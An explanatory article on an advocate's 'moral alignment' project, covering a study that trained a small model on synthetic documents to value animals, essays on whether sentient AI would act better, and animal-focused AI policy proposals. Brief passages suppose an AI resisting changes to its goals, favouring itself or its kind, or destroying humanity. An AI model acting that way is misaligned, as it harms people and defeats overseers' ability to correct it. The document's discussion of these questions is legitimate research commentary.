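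Other readers thought the idea was familiar. One pointed to a Brookings Institution paper that distinguishes "direct" alignment with the wishes of whoever runs an AI from "social" alignment with the interests of society. Another recalled that before large language models, "alignment" usually meant what Bar now called moral alignment. The best-known example is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under this plan, an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, then act on the wishes that converged.

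Yudkowsky's plan consults only humans, so animals would benefit only if these wiser humans turned out to care about them. A philosophical paper from 2023 had already proposed a version that directly includes the interests of all sentient beings. It compares leaving animals out with consulting only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Those left out might still do well, but nobody would accept the risk on their behalf. The paper also warns that it may not be clear whether, all things considered, anyone should try to implement the alternative.

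People had also considered animals and digital minds together before. *AI, Animals, and Digital Minds 2024* looks back on a conference that followed another the year before. Bar therefore invented neither the question nor the sentientist answer. His essay makes the narrower claim that no organisation, name or community yet united the whole field. A reader of the blogger's post took a similar view, writing that the proposal to develop the subject as a field of its own was new, and came at a time when rapid progress in AI had made animal advocates more willing to listen.

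Another reader asked what the new field would do that AI for Animals did not. Bar replied that it would also cover humans and digital minds. AI for Animals already discussed digital minds, as he acknowledges in his essay, so the main addition was humans. Bar insists in the essay that humans belong in the movement for their own sake, but he offers few projects specifically for them. The same reader thought that an ethical pledge was Bar's most practical idea, and that a movement about animals might as well be described as one.

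### Can anyone train an AI to care about animals?

Bar was less sure of tractability than of effective altruism's other two criteria. He admitted there was little evidence, but gave two reasons for hope: many people in AI sympathise with animals and digital minds more than the public does, and people's stated values are better than their conduct. Both reasons concern persuasion, but a company that agreed with Bar would still have to get the values into its models and keep them there.

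In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested whether this can be done. They work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a research group separate from Bar's Center. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on about 3,000 documents that another AI had written to resemble reports from respected institutions. Many of the documents described AI assistants as naturally developing empathy for non-humans, but none told the model to care about animals. They trained a second copy on sample conversations in which an assistant gave compassionate answers.

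Brazilek and Tidmarsh then tested both copies on the Animal Harm Benchmark, which CaML has since renamed Animal Norms in Moral Assessment. It has 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and city planning. A third AI model marks each answer pass or fail on up to 13 points, such as whether it considers the animals' interests or offers a less harmful alternative. A model that refuses to discuss the problem scores badly. The researchers ran the test 30 times, then trained both copies on ordinary examples unrelated to animals and tested them again.

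| Further training on unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents gave a large advantage at first, but ordinary training removed nearly all of it. The remaining half-point difference is not statistically significant. This matters for Bar's plan because companies train their models far more than this. It also complicates his argument for acting early, since values a company adds at one stage may not survive the next.

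The first copy was trained on about 27 times as much animal-related text as the second, so its lead may not be due to the form of the text. The second copy's score also rose by 11 points during training unrelated to animals, which suggests that the benchmark partly measures skill at answering questions.

To test more fairly whether the content mattered, Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared animal-welfare documents with similar documents about urban density. The model trained on the animal-welfare documents scored 55.7 per cent, against 44.8 per cent for the other. It also showed more compassion towards humans, whom its training documents never mentioned, and this effect remained after further training. They found no significant change on tests of corrigibility, power-seeking or general ability. At least for one small model, these results fit Bar's claims that concern for animals can go together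 with concern for people and with human control.

CaML's *Our Research* leads with the 11-point gain and the lasting effect on compassion towards humans, but leaves out the loss of the documents' advantage in the other experiment. The researchers are more candid in the paper, where they say they had not checked the AI marker against human experts or corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The marker was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same model that wrote the training documents. When the researchers tried documents by different AI models, those by Gemini produced the best score, 46.7 per cent, against 38.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3 for Grok-4-Fast. They attributed this to the quality of the documents, but Gemini may also have favoured answers that resembled its own writing.

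Values might last longer if developers introduced them earlier in training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that Tice and colleagues trained models in 2025 on documents describing AI as well-behaved and found that the effect survived later training. Tice's team started with models that had not yet learned to act as assistants, while the CaML researchers used one that had. The order of training may explain the different results, but nobody has yet tested this for compassion towards animals.

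The benchmark is some progress on one of Bar's short-term goals, though he noted in the essay that others had already begun such work. CaML has expanded it to 115 questions, and anyone can run it through Inspect, the British government's free software for testing AI models. No experiment has addressed the remaining part of Bar's question, whether a large AI company would train a model to do well on it.

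## The Moral Alignment Center and Bar's work since April 2025

In March 2025 Bar called for a community to unite people working on AI for humans, animals and digital minds. He had already started an organisation for this purpose, the Moral Alignment Center, and promised to introduce it in a later post. As of December 2025, his forum profile listed no such post.

### What is known of the Center

Bar describes the Center as a "community-building initiative" to make AI development benefit all sentient beings. In March 2025 he wrote that he had co-founded it, but in a profile he says he started it and is looking for "collaborators, volunteers and a co-founder". Sentientism calls him the founder. No other founder's name is on record. A first partner may have left, or Bar may have used "co-founded" loosely.

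Bar's biography on Sentientism links only to a LinkedIn page for the Center. As of December 2026, there is no record of the Center having its own website, legal registration, staff, funding, events or publications. Bar had also promised a map of the organisations in the field, research ideas, a list of interventions and a discussion of strategy. None appeared on the forum as a separate post in 2025, although one of his essays ends with a few research suggestions.

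Bar's work on other people's projects is better documented. *AI, Animals, & Digital Minds 2025*, the website of a London conference, lists him on the planning team as "Agenda Content Developer". The event began with a day of talks and workshops, and participants set the programme for the weekend that followed. Speakers included the philosophers Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and David Pearce. The organiser was AI for Animals, whose San Francisco conference Bar had attended in February.

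### The power-ethics gap

On 16 April 2025 Bar published an essay about the "power-ethics gap", his term for human power growing faster than human ethics. He defines intelligence as the ability to make accurate predictions about increasingly complex hypothetical situations, power as intelligence combined with data, ethics as the principles that guide right action, and wisdom as the ability to combine power with ethics. He compares power to a car's speed and ethics to the driver's skill. An expert driving slowly poses little risk, but an unskilled driver at high speed will probably end in disaster. In Bar's view, humanity keeps accelerating while its driving barely improves, and he expects AI to widen the gap dramatically.

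Bar says the gap between power and ethics has caused more suffering and death over time. He doesn't say how to measure either one, so nobody can check how fast the gap is growing. The claim is most plausible for farmed animals, because technical progress allowed farmers to confine them by the billion. It is easier to dispute for humans, because most countries abolished slavery during the same centuries in which power grew fastest.

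Bar partly blames the founders of AI safety for the field's neglect of ethics. He says Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing shaped the field, believes that almost no beings except humans are sentient. Bar calls this a "significant blind spot" and says the science suggests that probably all vertebrates, and possibly many invertebrates, can feel. But Yudkowsky's view of animals does not explain why so many researchers concentrate on control. Many do so because they fear that an uncontrolled AI would kill everyone, and that fear does not depend on which animals can feel.

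Bar then proposes several terms. "Value selection" is the choice of which values AI should pursue, as distinct from the technical work of making it pursue them. "Human-centric alignment" means aligning AI mainly with human interests and control. "Sentientkind alignment" means aligning it with the well-being of all sentient beings, whom Bar calls "sentientkind" by analogy with "humankind". He also wants separate terms for a controllable AI with bad values and an uncontrollable AI with good values. To illustrate the first case, one reader asked what would happen if a powerful, obedient AI fell into the hands of a racist or a speciesist (someone who discounts a being's interests because of its species).

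These categories can overlap. Bar defines "human-centric AI" as AI that follows whatever values humans choose. If humans chose to protect every being that can feel, the same system would be both human-centric and aligned with sentientkind.

Bar uses "human alignment" to mean improving people's own ethics. Humans build AI, and AI may build superintelligence, so he thinks a good outcome probably requires all three to be ethical. Evolution favoured survival over goodness, which in his view has left people smart but not necessarily wise. He suggests that human alignment may need its own movement, but does not explain how one could succeed in the five to ten years he thought might remain before artificial general intelligence.

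The essay also widens "moral alignment" beyond the choice of AI's values to include keeping AI under human control and making humans more ethical. This weakens his earlier argument that the field is neglected. That argument compared the field's funding with that of AI safety, but under the new definition, much AI safety work is part of moral alignment.

### Would an AI with feelings behave better?

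In his next essay, published on 18 May 2025, Bar asks whether an AI that had experiences would behave more ethically than one that did not. He calls his thoughts preliminary and spends much of the essay posing questions, but he thinks a superintelligence without experiences would be extremely dangerous.

His reasons start from a view of reality he had described on the Sentientism podcast about three weeks earlier. According to Sentientism's show notes, he grew up in a secular family in "a very religious country" and asked himself what he could know with complete certainty. His answer was his own experience at that moment. He described science as a way of predicting people's experiences, and found it "funny" to call experience an illusion, since it is the only information anyone receives. Starting from one's own experience, he said, "brings you more compassion".

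In forum comments, Bar has since applied the same idea to value. He wrote that truth matters only so far as someone experiences it or it affects experience, and that variety between lives has no value if nobody experiences it. But being certain of one's own experience does not prove that nothing else exists. Someone could also agree that only experiences matter morally and still deny that an agent must have experiences to act well.

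In the essay, Bar names four factors that determine how ethically an AI behaves: its understanding of reality, its understanding of morality, its power and its willingness to act. He argues that a superintelligence that felt nothing would understand practically nothing about reality, because he holds that the world consists of experiences. Such an AI might know which processes in the brain cause pain and predict exactly how a person in pain would behave, but it would never learn what pain is like. Bar compares it to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, who knows every scientific fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she finally sees red, she seems to learn something new. Bar acknowledges another interpretation, in which Mary only gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognise red.

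Bar thinks the AI's understanding of morality would be similarly hollow. It would know that people prefer happiness to suffering, but this would mean no more to it than a preference for red over green. He cites studies of people born unable to feel pain, who can understand intellectually that others are in pain but often underestimate it. These studies support a weaker claim than Bar's, because people who misjudge how much something hurts may still know why pain matters, and better information might correct their mistake.

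Bar's argument could also conflict with his animal advocacy, because nobody knows what it is like to be a hen or a shrimp, yet he expects people to care about both. He could answer that humans at least know pain and pleasure in general. He also accepts that feelings can distort moral judgement, as when people favour someone they love. He wonders whether an AI might need experiences only briefly, while developers train its values.

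Bar does not know whether a lack of experience would make the AI better or worse at predicting events. If it were worse, it would make more mistakes even with good intentions. In April he said that greater power makes a deeper understanding of reality possible, but in May he said that an AI could be immensely powerful and still "clueless". He thinks superintelligence may arrive before sentient AI, and that this could justify slowing or pausing development.

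The remaining issue is willingness to act, since an AI might understand what is good and do nothing about it. Bar asks whether having feelings would make an AI more willing, but notes that a sentient AI would probably care about itself too.

By Bar's account, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that an AI needs empathy and thinks its supporters misunderstand utility functions, the rules by which an agent ranks possible outcomes. If those rules give a low score to outcomes in which someone suffers, the AI will try to prevent suffering whether or not it feels anything. Bar objects that an AI designed to maximise one thing today might maximise another tomorrow, and he thinks morality needs a deeper basis to survive such changes. A good answer, in theory, is that an AI pursuing a certain outcome has a reason to resist any change of goal that would make that outcome less likely.

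Today's models, however, get their values from training. In the CaML experiments, ordinary further training removed most of the advantage one model had gained from documents about compassion for animals. Bar is right to worry about how long an AI's values will last, but there is no evidence that feelings would preserve them.

The history Bar told in March is also evidence against his view, since humans have feelings and still built factory farms. Bar attributes this to people's conflicting interests, and he believes that most people would choose to be kind in a world without such conflicts. But an AI without feelings has no pain to avoid and no pleasure to seek, so giving it feelings would add a source of conflict.

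In a similar objection, a reader wrote that a conscious AI might be more likely to conclude that suffering is bad, but might also put its own suffering, or that of its kind, above everyone else's, as nearly all animals do. Humans could then be worse off than under a neutral machine. If suffering were an unavoidable part of how the AI worked, it might want to destroy both itself and humanity, whether as a punishment, to prevent anyone from creating it again, or as a mercy. Someone replied that a superintelligence might be much better than people at reducing its own suffering, but called this "very speculative".

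In his essay, Bar mentions one possible way around the problem, which is to build AI with the useful functions of consciousness but no capacity to suffer. Aman Agarwal and Shimon Edelman have explored how to do this. Bar left the wider question of AI welfare to a second article, which had not appeared on the forum by December 2025.

Some researchers would rather avoid conscious AI. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) recommend non-conscious AI, among other measures. They argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious and that granting personhood to advanced AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They focus on rights and control, while Bar focuses on whether an AI can understand morality. Bar admits that people will probably never know for certain whether an AI is sentient. If so, developers could not be sure they had built the kind of AI either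 side wants.

In a later comment, Bar expanded his list to six factors by adding an agent's personal preferences and its environment. He agreed with someone who had pointed out that discovering what is right does not guarantee the motivation to do it. The new list deals better with the danger of an AI favouring its own kind, because it separates what an AI wants for itself from what it understands about morality.

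### Animals and digital minds in AI policy

Bar's most practical work on AI in 2025 was a review of how international AI policy treats non-humans. It began as a project for a course on AI governance, and Alistair Stewart, the lead organiser of the London conference, posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 July. A year later, Stewart confirmed in *The Animal Gap in AI Governance* that he and Bar had done the analysis together.

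They found very little about animals. A 2018 draft of the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI mentioned harm to animals under its principle of avoiding harm. The final version referred instead to "all living beings", though its checklist still included a question for developers about risks to animals. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has no substantive provision on animals, but a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in the same month as the review, lists risks to "non-human welfare". UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics mentions animal welfare in its preamble. Serbia's was the only national AI policy they found that mentioned animals.

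Stewart and Bar proposed adding the protection of sentient non-humans to the AI Act's core values and requiring developers to assess risks to them. Systems that directly affect animals, such as those used in farming and experiments, would count as high-risk. The Act would ban AI that worsens the welfare of animals used for food, clothing, labour, experiments or entertainment, and AI that harms the well-being of potentially sentient systems. Experts in animal welfare and artificial sentience would join the Act's governing bodies.

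They suggested that the United Nations adopt a declaration on stewardship for all beings and a new development goal for the welfare of future non-biological beings. They also wanted two seats on the UN's advisory body on AI, one for animals and one for artificial sentience. That body had already published its final report in 2024, so the new members would have had little influence unless it took on further work.

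The legal case is stronger for animals than for digital minds. Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires governments to "pay full regard to the welfare requirements of animals" in policy areas including technological development, while respecting religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. The article does not cover software, so the proposals on artificial sentience would need another legal basis.

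The proposed ban could also be difficult to apply. Bar had conceded in March that AI used to run factory farms more efficiently might slightly improve the animals' welfare, so regulators would have to decide whether each system helped or harmed the animals. The review calls its proposals "deliberately ambitious" and leaves it to others to work out how to get them adopted. There is no record of any institution adopting one.

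In 2026 Stewart repeated several of the proposals but confined them to animals. His proposed ban now covered only AI systems that directly inflict suffering, not every system that worsens welfare. He also described ways powerful AI could leave animal advocates without influence. For example, deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings made with AI) could discredit genuine footage of animal abuse, the kind of evidence on which Bar built his career.

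### A non-profit for urban animals

In 2026 Bar returned to the subject of animals, proposing a global non-profit for free-living animals in cities. These include pigeons, mice, lizards, hedgehogs and stray cats, as well as migrating birds and others that pass through. He argues that people design cities without considering these animals, and that most groups that help urban animals concentrate on cats and dogs. In one study of a pigeon colony, about 45 per cent of the young died within a month of leaving the nest, mainly from hunger.

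Bar estimates that between 5 and 50 billion vertebrates live in cities at any moment, possibly more than the roughly 30 billion he gives for factory farms. He got the range by asking different AI systems, which gave similar answers. He says most of it is extrapolated from limited local data. The agreement between the systems is weak evidence, since they may have been trained on the same sources. He counts up to 10 billion birds, a few billion mice and rats, at most a few billion reptiles, amphibians and fish, about a billion cats and dogs, and probably fewer than a billion other mammals. Even if "a few" means five, these add up to about 22 billion, less than half the top of his range.

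Insects are far more numerous. Bar estimates that there are around 100 quadrillion, or about 20 million for each person living in a city, but he has no specific way to help them.

He also suggests more concrete measures. Cities could use contraceptive bait for rats instead of poison, although researchers still dispute how well it works. People who feed street cats could put the food out of hedgehogs' reach, because hedgehogs that gather at feeding spots may spread a severe form of scabies. Replacing steady red lights with blinking ones on the tallest towers in the United States and Canada could save about 2.5 million birds a year. The proposal's main use of AI is in self-driving cars, which could learn to detect small animals near or under the vehicle.

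Several of these measures help one animal without helping another. Cats wearing brightly coloured collars killed about 54 per cent fewer birds, reptiles and amphibians, but still caught rats and mice, which Bar also wants to protect. He acknowledges that saving predators may harm their prey, and that glass designed to prevent bird collisions may have large effects on insects. He leaves open whether the main aim should be to improve urban animals' lives or to reduce their numbers.

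Bar expects much of the benefit to be indirect. Urban animals live in the open and people meet them every day, so their individual stories are easier to follow and tell than those of the farmed animals he had tracked with Camera on Animal. He hopes that sympathy for urban animals will extend to wild and farmed animals, and that the subject will attract people who would never join an animal-rights group. He cites no study of whether this happens.

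Someone at Wild Animal Initiative, a research funder, was the first commenter to challenge his claim of neglect. Bar had originally credited the group with a single pigeon study. The commenter pointed out that the group had funded more than 80 projects, many of them relevant to urban animals, and that much of this work did not need an "urban" label. Bar promised to add this, and the post now includes it. Another reader thought people would respond better to local groups, such as one for New York's wildlife. Bar agreed that local branding had advantages but still wanted a global body to do research and connect the groups. He does not say he will found it himself.

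For more on urban animals, Bar directs readers to his personal website, The Alien Journalist, whose name recalls Sentient's "Alien Dictionary". His forum profile links to this site and still says that he is focused on the AI initiative and looking for a co-founder, but most of the comments on the profile are about animal advocacy. In one, he urges activists to stop calling themselves the vegan movement and to welcome meat-eaters who will protest, vote or write to politicians for animals. In another, he writes that the interests of humans and animals "are not just going to magically align due to new technology". He was more hopeful about technology in March 2025, when he thought abundance might reduce conflicts between humans and animals.
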